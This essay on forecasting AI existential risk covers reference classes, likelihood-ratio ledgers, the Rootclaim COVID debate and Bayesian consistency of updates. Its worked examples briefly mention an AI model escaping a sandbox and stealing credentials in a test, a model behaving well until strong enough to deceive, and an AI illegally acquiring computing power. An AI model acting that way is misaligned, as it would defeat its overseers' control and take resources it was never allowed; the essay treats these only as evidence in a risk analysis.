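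In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Bates gives a best estimate of 1.6% for the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. But Bates warns that a mean is misleading when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and prefers to show the whole distribution. The distribution better describes what someone thinks, but the mean is still the right number to use for a decision that depends on expected losses. Our forecaster at 0.6% is 99% sure that the technology class is the right one, and most of the expected loss comes from the other 1%.

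### What makes a case comparable

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every informative theory of probability faces the reference class problem, so switching theories does not avoid it. The problem is most obvious for frequentists, who define a probability as a frequency within some class. But people who base probability on symmetry between possible cases must decide how to divide up the cases, and those who base it on the physical tendencies of a set-up must say which set-up they mean. People who treat probability as a degree of belief can avoid the problem by allowing any coherent set of beliefs, but if they add that beliefs ought to follow observed frequencies, they have to say which frequencies.

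Hájek's remedy is to treat conditional probabilities as basic. On this view, a driver has no single probability of crashing, only a probability given that they are young, or given that they live in a certain town. This removes the puzzle about which figure is the true one, but an insurer still has to choose which figure to use when setting the premium.

Insurers handle the reference class problem well enough in practice because they make many predictions at once and can correct them for groups where they fail. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that statistical tools can reduce the problem in this setting but can't solve it for an individual case. This limit applies to a catastrophe that happens at most once.

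A randomized trial provides evidence that attention to base rates helps with ordinary forecasts. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo 2019) reviews the work of a team that took part in a forecasting tournament run from 2011 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The team randomly assigned some of its volunteers to a training module that took less than an hour and taught them to look for comparison classes. Over four years, the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of the untrained. The module also covered other techniques, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of base rates. Most of the questions were about political events within a year or so.

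Forecasters often call using reference classes "taking the outside view", as opposed to taking an inside view built from the details of the case. Two years after the review, Kokotajlo wrote on a forum that the phrase now did more harm than good. People were using it for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounded like science fiction. Kokotajlo guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class at all, and worried that people trusted the other methods because reference classes had done well in experiments. Kokotajlo advised dropping the phrase and naming the specific method instead.

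Some commenters thought this went too far and that saying "an" outside view would be enough to avoid implying there is only one. Another commenter proposed a useful test. If the case in dispute differs from the members of a class more than they differ from one another, the forecaster is drawing an analogy and shouldn't call it a reference class. For most purposes, 2027 belongs in a reference class with past years, since it will probably be more like 2026 than 2026 was like 1950. Advanced AI seems to fail the test for both of the popular classes. It differs from mammoths and Neanderthals more than they differed from each other, and an AI that could do all human work would differ from cars and electricity in a way that they don't differ from each other. An analogy can still be informative, but the success of base rates in forecasting elections is no reason to trust it.

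### Records that only survivors can keep

Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries, without going extinct. Laplace's rule turns that record into an extinction probability of about 0.03% per century. But nobody can observe the extinction of their own species, so anyone looking back will find a record of survival, whether the true risk was 0.01% or 1% per century. If we take our existence as given, the record is equally likely under both rates, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the record is not evidence for one rate over the other. This is an observation selection effect, a distortion that arises because only survivors can see the evidence.

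Some people think humanity's survival record is useful evidence about the risk of extinction. If the risk were 1% per century, the chance of lasting 3,000 centuries would be less than one in a trillion, so our existence might seem to count heavily against a rate that high. Philosophers still disagree about whether people should treat their own existence as evidence or as a condition for having any evidence.

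Forecasters can partly avoid the question by using records that don't depend on human survival, such as craters on the Moon or the lifespans of other mammal species. They can also count smaller disasters. The 81 years without nuclear use are good evidence about the use of single weapons, because almost everyone would have survived to record an attack, but they are harder to interpret as evidence about a war that would have killed nearly everyone.

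This selection effect weakens AI sceptics' favourite statistic, that no technology has ever wiped out humanity, because everyone alive will find this to be true however dangerous technology is. A better statistic for the sceptics is that no technology has suddenly killed even a tenth of humanity, since such a disaster would have left plenty of witnesses. Smaller AI disasters would leave witnesses too, and *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project that forecasts them, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives.

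### The case against using any of these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't rely on forecasts of AI extinction. The reference class problem is the first part of their argument. They are concerned with legitimacy, because they think a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a justification that reasonable people can't simply reject. They don't object to forecasting in general, or to probabilities for unique events in principle. They reissued the essay in October 2026 because they thought the newer estimates were no more rigorous.

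Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways a forecaster could estimate the probability of AI extinction. The first is induction from past cases. They accept that choosing a reference class always takes judgement, and that this is harder for some events than others. For car accidents, different choices might change the estimate by 20%. Tetlock has defended the method even for a Greek exit from the eurozone, which one could class with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction is much less like any past event. They argue that animal extinctions and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

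The second way is deduction from a theory, which works for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can extrapolate to impacts nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, and no comparable theory exists for either.

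That leaves subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a way to avoid explaining an estimate. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Their written reasons, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, were the same kind of speculation anyone might offer.

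Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could reveal a forecaster's skill at estimating the probability of catastrophe. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that the second never gives a probability below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the second forecaster errs on only one event in a hundred, and only slightly. To be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better, one would need about a trillion forecasts under the Brier score, or about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely.

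These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance, the other gives each a one-in-a-million chance, and none of them happens. The likelihood ratio is then about 20 in favour of the second forecaster. People can therefore detect exaggerated fears of rare events if there are hundreds of such events. The remaining objection is harder to answer. Someone who is excellent at predicting elections has no special authority on whether aliens will land, and Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction is similarly remote from anything on which forecasters have proved themselves. They would still trust forecasting specialists over AI experts if they had to choose, though superforecasters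 have so far tended to underestimate AI progress.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI is immensely powerful are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Logarithmic scoring may also push estimates up, since a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. They leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI.

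A reader replied under the essay that the uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented situation. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why a policy shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. This objection seems right. A government can use a burden of proof to decide what to do when nobody knows the probability, but a burden of proof isn't evidence that the probability is low.

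The blogger Scott Alexander had already answered part of the argument in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He points out that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not the amount of information behind it. A fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias both have a 50% chance of heads. Someone who knew nothing about AI should also say 50%, which is what Laplace's rule gives after no trials. Most people find that absurd, and Alexander takes this as a sign that they know something relevant. They know that most technologies don't destroy the world, which supports a low prior. They also know that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts, which is a reason not to treat it as a typical technology.

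Forecasters who decline to give a number still have to choose a reference class. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome and say they haven't tried to quantify probabilities. Their forecast depends on AI resembling earlier general-purpose technologies, but a reader can't tell whether they put the chance of the alternative at one in ten or one in a million.

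They are more convincing about how the public hears these numbers. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, concedes that most people who hear an expert give a 20% chance of extinction will assume the expert used a well-understood procedure, because rain forecasts and surgical odds are produced that way. A client whose financial adviser gave a 0.05% chance of ruin would be angry to learn that it was a guess, even an honest one. An expert who says 20% can prevent the misunderstanding by explaining where the number came from. They might say, for instance, that they gave 40% of the weight to a comparison with displaced species and that nobody has tested whether the comparison holds.

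## Putting numbers on the strength of evidence

Once two people have chosen their priors, they can use a likelihood-ratio ledger to work out how far the evidence should move each of them. With a ledger, they add up the evidence instead of trading one alarming or reassuring fact at a time, as people do in most arguments. They first write a single list of facts that both accept. Each person then privately writes down the two probabilities that make up each fact's likelihood ratio, and adds the resulting weights, in decibans, to their prior.

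### A ledger for two people

Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. From their reference classes, Ana gets odds of 1 to 20, or about 5%, and Ben gets 1 to 200, or about 0.5%. They agree on four facts. The table gives their probabilities for each fact, first if there will be a catastrophe and then if there won't. The probabilities are invented, and the weights are rounded to the nearest deciban.

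| | Ana | Ana's weight | Ben | Ben's weight | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1 to 20 | −13 | 1 to 200 | −23 | 10 |
| In a test, a model broke out of a sealed-off environment and stole credentials | 90% / 30% | +5 | 90% / 75% | +1 | 4 |
| AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected | 60% / 30% | +3 | 60% / 40% | +2 | 1 |
| No treaty limits how capable AI systems may become | 80% / 40% | +3 | 50% / 25% | +3 | 0 |
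| No AI accident has yet killed a large number of people | 72% / 90% | −1 | 20% / 80% | −6 | 5 |
| Posterior probability | 32% | −3 | 0.45% | −23 | 20 |

Ana ends at 32%, while Ben ends almost where he started. Their final odds differ by a factor of about 107, or 20 decibans. Ten of those decibans come from their priors, and nine more come from two lines. On one, Ben thinks a technology capable of ending civilisation would probably have caused a smaller disaster by now, and Ana doesn't. On the other, they disagree about whether a model would break out of a test in a safe world. They don't need to discuss treaties, because each person's two probabilities on that line have a ratio of 2, even though the probabilities themselves differ.

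If Ana kept her own prior and used Ben's ratios, she would be at 4.3%. If Ben kept his prior and used Ana's ratios, he would be at 4.6%. The gap almost disappears because the difference in ratios now offsets the difference in priors. This is a coincidence of these numbers, not a reason for either of them to settle on 4.5%. If they agreed on any one set of ratios, the 10-deciban difference in their priors would remain, and they would have to go back to reference classes. They can also swap a single ratio. If Ana adopted only Ben's ratio for accidents, she would be at 13%.

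Knowing how much evidence someone has already accepted also helps. A person who starts at 0.1% and now says 10% has moved by about 20 decibans, while a person with the same prior who now says 90% has moved by about 40. Both think the evidence points strongly towards catastrophe, so one more story about a misbehaving model is unlikely to persuade the first person, who has probably already counted many like it.

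### From codebreaking to intelligence analysis

Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good used this kind of arithmetic at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. They needed to know whether two German naval messages, lined up in a certain way, came from an Enigma machine in the same position. If so, they had the same letter in the same place about once in 17 letters, and otherwise about once in 26. Each match was worth a factor of 26/17, or 1.8 decibans, in favour of the alignment, and each mismatch counted about 0.09 decibans against it. With 20 matches in 200 letters, the total is 20 decibans, a factor of about 100. Turing named the unit after Banbury, the town where printers made the sheets for the procedure. Good, who later set out the theory in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), thought that a deciban was about the smallest change in evidence a person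 can perceive.

The codebreakers had two advantages over anyone estimating the chance of a catastrophe. They could measure their ratios from letter frequencies, and they soon found out whether an alignment was right.

In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards proposed that people judge the likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence and a computer multiply the ratios. His experiments suggested that people were better at judging single pieces of evidence than at combining them, when they usually adjusted their estimates too little. Edwards and colleagues tested the idea in a large simulation, published in 1968, in which volunteers read intelligence reports from an imaginary future and estimated the chances of various wars. The computer's odds were far more extreme than those of people who read the same reports and estimated the final odds themselves. Edwards saw this as a gain in efficiency,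 but the imaginary world had no right answer, so the experiment couldn't establish whether the more extreme odds were more accurate.

The US Central Intelligence Agency tried the method on real questions in the 1970s. Charles Fisk compared Bayesian with conventional estimates of the chance that the Soviet Union would attack China after the 1969 border clashes. Nicholas Schweitzer described a later trial on the risk of another Arab–Israeli war, in which analysts regularly rated new items of evidence. The calculated probabilities moved away from fifty-fifty faster and further than the analysts' own overall judgements. Schweitzer also thought the analysts spent less time arguing about conclusions and more time arguing about what each item meant.

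Neither war broke out during the trials, so the lower probabilities look better in hindsight, but two cases are very little evidence about whether the method works. The trials are better evidence that professionals can keep a ledger going for months and that doing so changes what they argue about. They don't rule out manipulation, since an analyst who wants a particular answer can easily work out which ratios will produce it.

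### How the total goes wrong

The most common mistake is to count the same evidence twice. The items have to be independent *given each hypothesis*. If they aren't, the second ratio has to take the first item as known:

P(*E*₁ and *E*₂ given *H*) = P(*E*₁ given *H*) × P(*E*₂ given *H* and *E*₁)

*Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* gives an example from AI. Suppose a pessimistic theory implied that training with human feedback probably wouldn't control a model like GPT-4, but it did. That result counts against the theory. But once human feedback has worked, nearly every theory predicts that related techniques will work too. If the pessimistic theory gave the first success a 20% chance and its rival gave it 80%, the ratio is 4 against the theory. If both then give the next technique a 95% chance of working, the ratio for that success is 1. Someone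 who counts another factor of 4 for each of five similar papers gets about 1,000, when the right answer is still 4. A useful check is whether any of the evidence was surprising, because a person who reaches an enormous ratio without being surprised has probably made a mistake.

Another mistake is to use a hypothesis too vague to predict anything. "AI will go badly" covers futures in which dangerous systems misbehave openly and others in which they behave well until they are strong enough not to need to. A person who counts bad behaviour as a warning and good behaviour as a sign of deception has made the hypothesis impossible to test. The remedy is to estimate the chance of the evidence under each version separately, then average the estimates, weighted by how likely each version is. If the two versions are equally likely, and good behaviour in tests has a 20% chance under the first and 95%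 under the second, its chance if catastrophe is coming is 57.5%. If its chance in a safe world is 80%, good behaviour has a likelihood ratio of 0.72 and bad behaviour a ratio of about 2.1. Good behaviour raises deception's share of the remaining danger from 50% to 83% in this example, but because its ratio is below 1, it must still lower the total probability of catastrophe.

People can also reach almost any conclusion by choosing which evidence to list. Suppose there are twenty independent facts, and ten each favour catastrophe by a factor of 2 while the other ten each count against it by the same factor. Together they cancel out, but someone who lists only the first ten gets 30 decibans, enough to raise a probability of 1% to 91%. So both sides should write the list, and it should include things that somebody expected but that didn't happen.

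*On coincidences and Bayesian reasoning, as applied to the origins of COVID-19* uses the example of a supposedly shuffled deck of cards that turns out to be in perfect order to show how to weigh a striking coincidence. Every other order is just as improbable after a fair shuffle, but the perfect order is suspicious because a rival hypothesis, that nobody shuffled the deck, makes it likely.

Finally, an extreme ratio is usually too extreme, because it leaves out the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong. If *p* is the probability of the evidence according to someone's model, ε the chance that the model is wrong, and *q* the probability of the evidence in that case, the probability to use is

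(1 − ε) × *p* + ε × *q*

With *p* at 1 in 10,000, ε at 1% and *q* at 50%, the result is about 1 in 200, so evidence that seemed worth 40 decibans is worth about 23. The same limit applies to a DNA match. The chance that a random innocent person matches may be one in a billion, but laboratories mix up samples far more often than that, so the likelihood ratio can't be anywhere near a billion.

People can also be too humble. Alexander's *Practically-A-Book Review* (2024) gives the example of a person who lists a hundred ways the sun might not rise tomorrow and, out of modesty, is only 99% sure that each won't happen. That person should put the probability of a sunrise at 37%. Very strong evidence is also quite common. A lottery winner who has cashed the cheque has evidence that overcomes odds of many millions to one, and would be silly to doubt the win.

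### Where combining evidence worked: climate sensitivity

Climate scientists have used the same method to estimate climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, after forty years of little progress on the question. A 1979 report put it between 1.5 and 4.5°C, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) still gave that as its likely range in 2013. The upper end of the range matters most for catastrophic risk.

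Steven Sherwood and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, combined three kinds of evidence: the physics of feedbacks such as changes in cloud cover, the warming since the nineteenth century, and the climate of the distant past, including the last ice age. They estimated how probable each body of evidence would be at every possible value of the sensitivity, rather than under just two hypotheses, and multiplied the results. Combining evidence can rule out values that no single line excludes. For example, if each of three independent lines of evidence is a third as probable at 5°C as at 3°C, all three together are one twenty-seventh as probable.

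Their 66% range was 2.6 to 3.9°C, and their 90% range was 2.3 to 4.7°C. When they repeated the calculation with other priors and with weaker assumptions about the evidence, the 66% range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5°C. In 2021 the IPCC, drawing heavily on this work, narrowed its likely range to 2.5 to 4°C.

Other researchers still dispute the result. Nicholas Lewis (2022), in *Objectively combining climate sensitivity evidence*, kept the equations but changed the statistical method, the prior and some of the inputs, and got a median of 2.16°C. James Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *Global warming in the pipeline*, used ice-age temperatures to argue for about 4.8°C. Vincent Cooper and colleagues (2024) also re-examined the last ice age, accounting for where the oceans had cooled, and their best estimate was 2.9°C.

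These estimates differ by a little more than a factor of two, which matters a lot for policy but is modest compared with the disagreements about AI. The method did well here partly because each possible value of the sensitivity implies specific temperatures, which scientists can compare with measurements. The lines of evidence also come from largely different data. And because Sherwood and colleagues published the whole calculation, Lewis could change one assumption at a time and show how each change affected the estimate.

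### Where it didn't: the Rootclaim debate

The entrepreneur Saar Wilf founded Rootclaim to apply explicit Bayesian reasoning to public controversies. Rootclaim's *What is the source of COVID 19 SARS CoV 2* started with a 78% chance that the virus had passed naturally from animals to people. Its final estimate, after accounting for the evidence, was an 89% chance that the virus had accidentally escaped from research designed to alter viruses. Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on Rootclaim's conclusions, and Peter Miller, a programmer with no public profile, accepted.

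Each side put up $100,000. They agreed on two judges. Will van Treuren has a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer is an applied mathematician with experience in virology. Each judge received $5,000 for roughly 100 hours of work. The debate had three sessions, which covered the early cases, the virus's genome, and how to combine the evidence. In each, both sides argued for an hour and a half and then took questions. Yuri Deigin, a biotech entrepreneur, stood in for Wilf in the second session.

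Each side could point to a remarkable coincidence. The pandemic started in Wuhan, which has one of the world's main coronavirus laboratories. But the first confirmed cases were at a market there that sold live wild animals. The virus also has a short genetic insertion, the furin cleavage site, which helps it infect the human airway and which scientists haven't found in any of its close relatives.

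Both judges decided for Miller and a natural origin. Alexander, who was paid $1,000 to hold the stakes, followed the debate and raised his probability of a natural origin from about 50% to 90%. Wilf didn't change his mind, and by the end Rootclaim had raised its probability of a lab leak.

*Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* compares explicit Bayesian analyses of the same facts by six people who followed or took part in the debate. Wilf's odds favoured a lab leak by about 500 to 1 (10 to the power 2.7). The judges and two observers favoured a natural origin by between 16 to 1 and 1,300 to 1. Miller's figures favoured a natural origin by 10 to the power 20.7, so the six results span 23 orders of magnitude. Miller's number deserves little attention, however, because Miller multiplied twenty doubtful steps together to mock the exercise, after Wilf had mentioned odds of 700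 million to one in the debate as an example of what happens without an allowance for error. Without Miller, the range is still almost six orders of magnitude.

Alexander compiled a comparison table that can be used to break that range into its components. The entries for Wilf and Stansifer are shown below, grouped and converted to decibans. Positive numbers are evidence for a lab leak.

| Evidence | Wilf | Stansifer | Gap |
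|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds, given an outbreak in Wuhan | +19 | +21 | −2 |
| First known cases at the market | −3 | −33 | 30 |
| No infected animal found | +6 | 0 | 6 |
| Furin cleavage site | +13 | +13 | 0 |
| Odd details of the site's sequence | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Virus binds well to human cells | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| Doubts that the laboratory would or could have made it | −7 | −25 | 18 |
| A cover-up would have had to succeed | −5 | −10 | 5 |
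| Total | +27 | −31 | 58 |

The judge who ruled against the lab leak started with slightly higher odds for it than Wilf did, and they agreed about the furin site. Two rows account for 48 of the 58 decibans. Miller argued that if a laboratory worker started the outbreak, the first cluster could have appeared anywhere in Wuhan, and only about one resident in 10,000 worked at the market. Wilf replied that a busy market is a plausible place for a cluster, so the chance of the first one appearing there after a lab leak should be at least 1%. He also thought that even a natural outbreak had less than a 3% chance of starting there, so the ratio of the two probabilities was at most about 3.

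Wilf was right that a ratio needs both probabilities. But a theory's probabilities for all possible locations must add up to one, and *bayesian reasoning on maps* applies this rule by drawing the probabilities on a map of the city. If the market gets a large share under the lab-leak theory, other busy places must get less. Alexander went through the same line and began at 10,000 to 1. He divided by four because the market was only one of the places where an animal could have infected someone, then by five because Wilf was so sure, which left 500 to 1. The five is a guess, and Wilf or Stansifer would have guessed differently.

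Wilf also objected to the way the numbers were combined. Wilf (2024) explains in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* that Rootclaim had moderated its own ratios to allow for error, while Miller had not. Wilf thought he could have claimed a million to one on the furin site but entered 20 to 1. If one side discounts its evidence and the other doesn't, averaging the two favours the side that exaggerated. This is a sound objection to averaging and a good reason to agree on a rule for extreme ratios before starting, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the verdict. Stansifer wrote 30,000 words of reasons and doubted that the calculation at the end was appropriate. Van Treuren thought Bayesian methods made reasoning easier to inspect without making it more objective.

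The debate may have changed onlookers' minds more than Wilf's. *Links For February 2026* (2026) reports that a prediction market on the lab leak had been as high as 86% in 2023, fell to about 50% after the debate and stood at 27% by February 2026. But much of that fall came long after the debate, and the market is really an opinion poll, since the question may never be answered. Rootclaim paid Miller, still puts the probability of a lab leak at 94%, and now offers challengers a debate conducted mostly in writing, so that memory and quick answers matter less.

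Specialists haven't converged either. Levin (2025), in *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19*, multiplied four factors, of 2.3, 20, 27 and 12, to get odds of about 14,900 to 1 for a lab leak. The physicist Michael Weissman, who also favours a lab leak, pointed out in the comments on *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis* (2025) that Levin had compared a lab leak only with a natural origin at the market. Evidence against the market isn't evidence against an animal infecting someone elsewhere. A 2022 paper found that the virus had probably entered humans twice, but *An Article in Science on Covid Origins Contains a Fundamental Error* argues that the paper's analysis favours a single entry once its Bayesian reasoning is corrected. According to Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026), the biologist Michael Worobey puts the chance of the market cluster arising by coincidence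 after a lab leak at 1 in 10,000. The World Health Organization's 2025 report said that much of the information needed to assess a lab leak was missing.

So two people can use a ledger to find where they disagree, to within a row or two, and still disagree as much as before. Alexander suggested training five people in Rootclaim's method, having them analyse the same question separately, and seeing whether their answers agree, which would be more informative than another debate. Wilf replied that this wouldn't convince a wide audience. The test would still be worth doing, because if trained people can't reproduce one another's ratios, nobody has much reason to rely on the total.

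### Whether anything before a catastrophe can count as evidence

The February 2026 post *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* makes the more basic objection that, for a catastrophe without precedent, the evidence available beforehand has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so people's estimates stay close to their priors.

The argument begins with frameworks, the post's term for background theories that make some explanations simple and others complicated. In one framework, an AI that pursues the wrong goal is the natural outcome. In another, building advanced AI is like risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Both are compatible with everything that has happened so far, including the absence of a catastrophe, and another year without one will fit both equally well. An asteroid strike is different, because any reasonable theory would use the same physics to calculate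 the asteroid's path.

The post adds that new findings can push the frameworks apart. Suppose a company's model discovers a large number of unknown security flaws. Someone in the first framework may conclude that AI is outrunning human control and raise their estimate. Someone in the second may expect the shock to wake up governments, and lower theirs. If findings keep widening and narrowing the gap like this, it follows a random walk. A gap of *D* decibans, with each finding changing it by one deciban and a fraction *w* of findings widening it, takes on average

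*D* / (1 − 2*w*)

findings to close, as long as *w* is below one half. For the 23 decibans between the concerned and sceptical groups, that is 115 findings if 40% of them widen the gap and 1,150 if 49% do. If more than half widen it, the two sides will probably never agree.

A reader objected that an ideal reasoner could learn a great deal about the risk from facts about algorithms, politics and economics. The post's author replied that the amount of data doesn't matter if the rival theories predict the same data. That reply is correct, though incomplete, and a quiet year is weak evidence.

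But the rival theories often make different predictions, contrary to the post's assumption. Someone who expects AI to improve gradually and someone who expects a sudden leap should give different probabilities to next year's test results. Small differences also accumulate, since a hundred independent observations with a ratio of 1.05 each multiply to a factor of about 130. The security example undermines the claim that the ratio is close to 1, because each side regards the discovery as informative. They disagree about whether it raises or lowers the probability of catastrophe, as Ana and Ben might about a line of their ledger, and they can argue about whether past shocks have led governments to act. The post also doesn't measure what fraction of findings widen the gap, so it can't establish that the two sides are unable to agree.

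The post's second argument is about defining a catastrophe as a *permanent* loss of humanity's potential. No finite stretch of history can prove such a loss, because people might recover later. This is a real difficulty for that definition, but not for one such as the death of a tenth of humanity within five years.

The post's practical advice is good even for someone who rejects the rest. It advises the two sides to look for an event that both would expect to come before a catastrophe, and to agree in advance in which direction it would shift their estimates. Its example is an AI system acquiring $100 million of computing power illegally and on its own. Suppose the concerned side's theory gives this a 40% chance by 2035 and the sceptics' theory gives it 2%. The event would then favour the concerned side's theory by a factor of 20, or 13 decibans, while its absence by 2035 would favour the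 sceptics' theory by a factor of 98/60, or about 2 decibans.

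## Checking whether beliefs move too much or too little

Two people who fill in a ledger learn how each of them reads the evidence, but not whether either reads it well. They can't wait until 2100 to find out, but they can check much sooner whether a person's successive estimates are consistent with each other, because someone who follows Bayes' rule can change their mind only in certain patterns, whatever the evidence turns out to be.

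### Today's probability is the average of tomorrow's

The forecaster in the earlier example, who put nuclear use at 5%, thought a treaty was 60% likely to lapse if nuclear use was coming and 30% likely if not. The overall chance of a lapse is 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 30%, or 31.5%. A lapse would raise the forecaster's estimate to 9.5%, and renewal would lower it to 2.9%. Weighted by how likely each one is, these two estimates average 5%, the same as the forecaster's original estimate.

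This holds for any hypothesis *H* and any evidence *E* that may or may not appear:

P(*H*) = P(*E*) × P(*H* given *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(*H* given not *E*)

The left side is today's probability, and the right side is the expected value of tomorrow's. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

A forecaster can follow the rule and still predict the direction of a change. Our forecaster thinks their estimate is 68.5% likely to fall. But the likely fall is only 2.1 percentage points and the less likely rise is 4.5, so the two balance when weighted by their probabilities, and it would be a mistake to lower the estimate today.

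The rule also limits how likely an estimate is to rise to a given level. Suppose someone's estimate is *p*, and they think it has a chance *r* of ever reaching a higher probability *q*. The futures in which it reaches *q* contribute *r* × *q* to the average, and the other futures can't contribute less than zero, so *r* can be at most *p*/*q*. Nobody should therefore think their estimate is more than 50% likely to ever double. Someone at 0.12%, the sceptics' median in the 2023 exchange, can give at most a 1.2% chance to ever reaching 10%.

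For downward moves, the same limit applies to the probability that there *won't* be a catastrophe. Someone who is 99.99% sure of doom can assign at most a 1% chance to ever dropping to 99%. But someone at 20% can assign up to about an 80% chance to dropping to 0.12% one day, since they already think there is an 80% chance of no catastrophe. The rule therefore limits sceptics' chance of becoming worried much more than it limits moderately worried people's chance of relaxing.

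### Foreseeing your own alarm

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies the rule to people who become more worried whenever a company releases a better AI model. If they expected the improvement, seeing it shouldn't change their estimate much. And if they expect the next model, on average, to leave them more worried, they should be more worried now.

Carlsmith's example is someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a hypothetical future model, will be "scary smart". They would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But GPT-6 is a long way off, and when they try to imagine it being scary smart, they guess only 20% for that case, which gives 18% overall. Then the model arrives, much as they expected, and their estimate rises to 50%. They would also have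 lost money if they had bet on their earlier guess. At 20%, they would have agreed to sell a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe for $30, on the condition that GPT-6 turned out to be scary smart. By the time they had to hand the ticket over, they would have valued it at $50.

According to Carlsmith, this happens because people can believe something in the abstract without feeling it until they see it. A recruit may agree that the trenches will be horrible and still be shocked by them. Carlsmith had agreed with a friend that AI agents would soon inhabit simulated worlds. When researchers then put 25 agents into a simulated town, Carlsmith felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation, although the news was no surprise.

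Carlsmith made the same mistake in a 2021 report, which put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5% and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. These numbers imply a risk of less than 8% if such AI exists. Carlsmith realised that anyone facing a machine better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion would probably be more worried than an 8% risk implies, and soon more than doubled the 5% estimate.

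The rule also applies to sceptics who are waiting for a signal. Someone might say they will take the risk seriously once a leading scientific journal publishes the argument for it. If they think there is a 10% chance of that, and it would raise their probability of catastrophe to 1%, their probability must already be at least 0.1%.

But a person's future alarm may not deserve any weight. People with a phobia of flying know that they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, and they shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. Carlsmith calls it a judgement call whether to trust the future self, and mostly sides with that self, who will have seen more. A future self who looks at advanced AI and feels calmer must then get the same trust.

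### When steady movement is legitimate

People should usually expect their beliefs to move towards what they already think is true. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election should be 99% sure that opening the newspaper will make them more confident. By the same logic, a sceptic about AI risk should expect to become less worried as evidence comes in. Carlsmith therefore considers it a warning sign if a sceptic keeps getting more worried.

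There are exceptions, and Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with this example. You are in a boat, and you think it 80% likely that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. You will probably pass the one-mile point without seeing a sign, so you should be 80% confident that your chance of dying will soon rise to 10%, even though you expect to survive.

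Some sceptical views about AI have this structure. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 90% chance of surpassing humans this century, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% if it does and zero if it doesn't. Their overall estimate is 1.8% now and will rise gradually to 2% as AI advances on schedule. This holds only if they don't expect to find out beforehand whether advanced AI is dangerous, just as the boater can't hear how big the waterfall is. It also justifies only a small rise, so if they reach 20% when AI arrives on schedule, something else has changed their mind.

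Counting evidence in only one direction isn't legitimate. Carlsmith recalls a 2018 conversation in which someone who was worried about AI offered to accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments against it.

Carlsmith also warns against applying the rule too strictly. If you press someone for the chance that the next president will be a potato, they may say one in 10⁵⁰ and a moment later one in 10⁴⁰, and it would be silly to accuse them of an irrational ten-billionfold update. Grace suggested that estimates may also swing because people can keep only some of the evidence in mind at a time. And a person who discovers that their old number was far too low should change it at once, because moving slowly for the sake of consistency would prolong the mistake.

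### Measuring the movement

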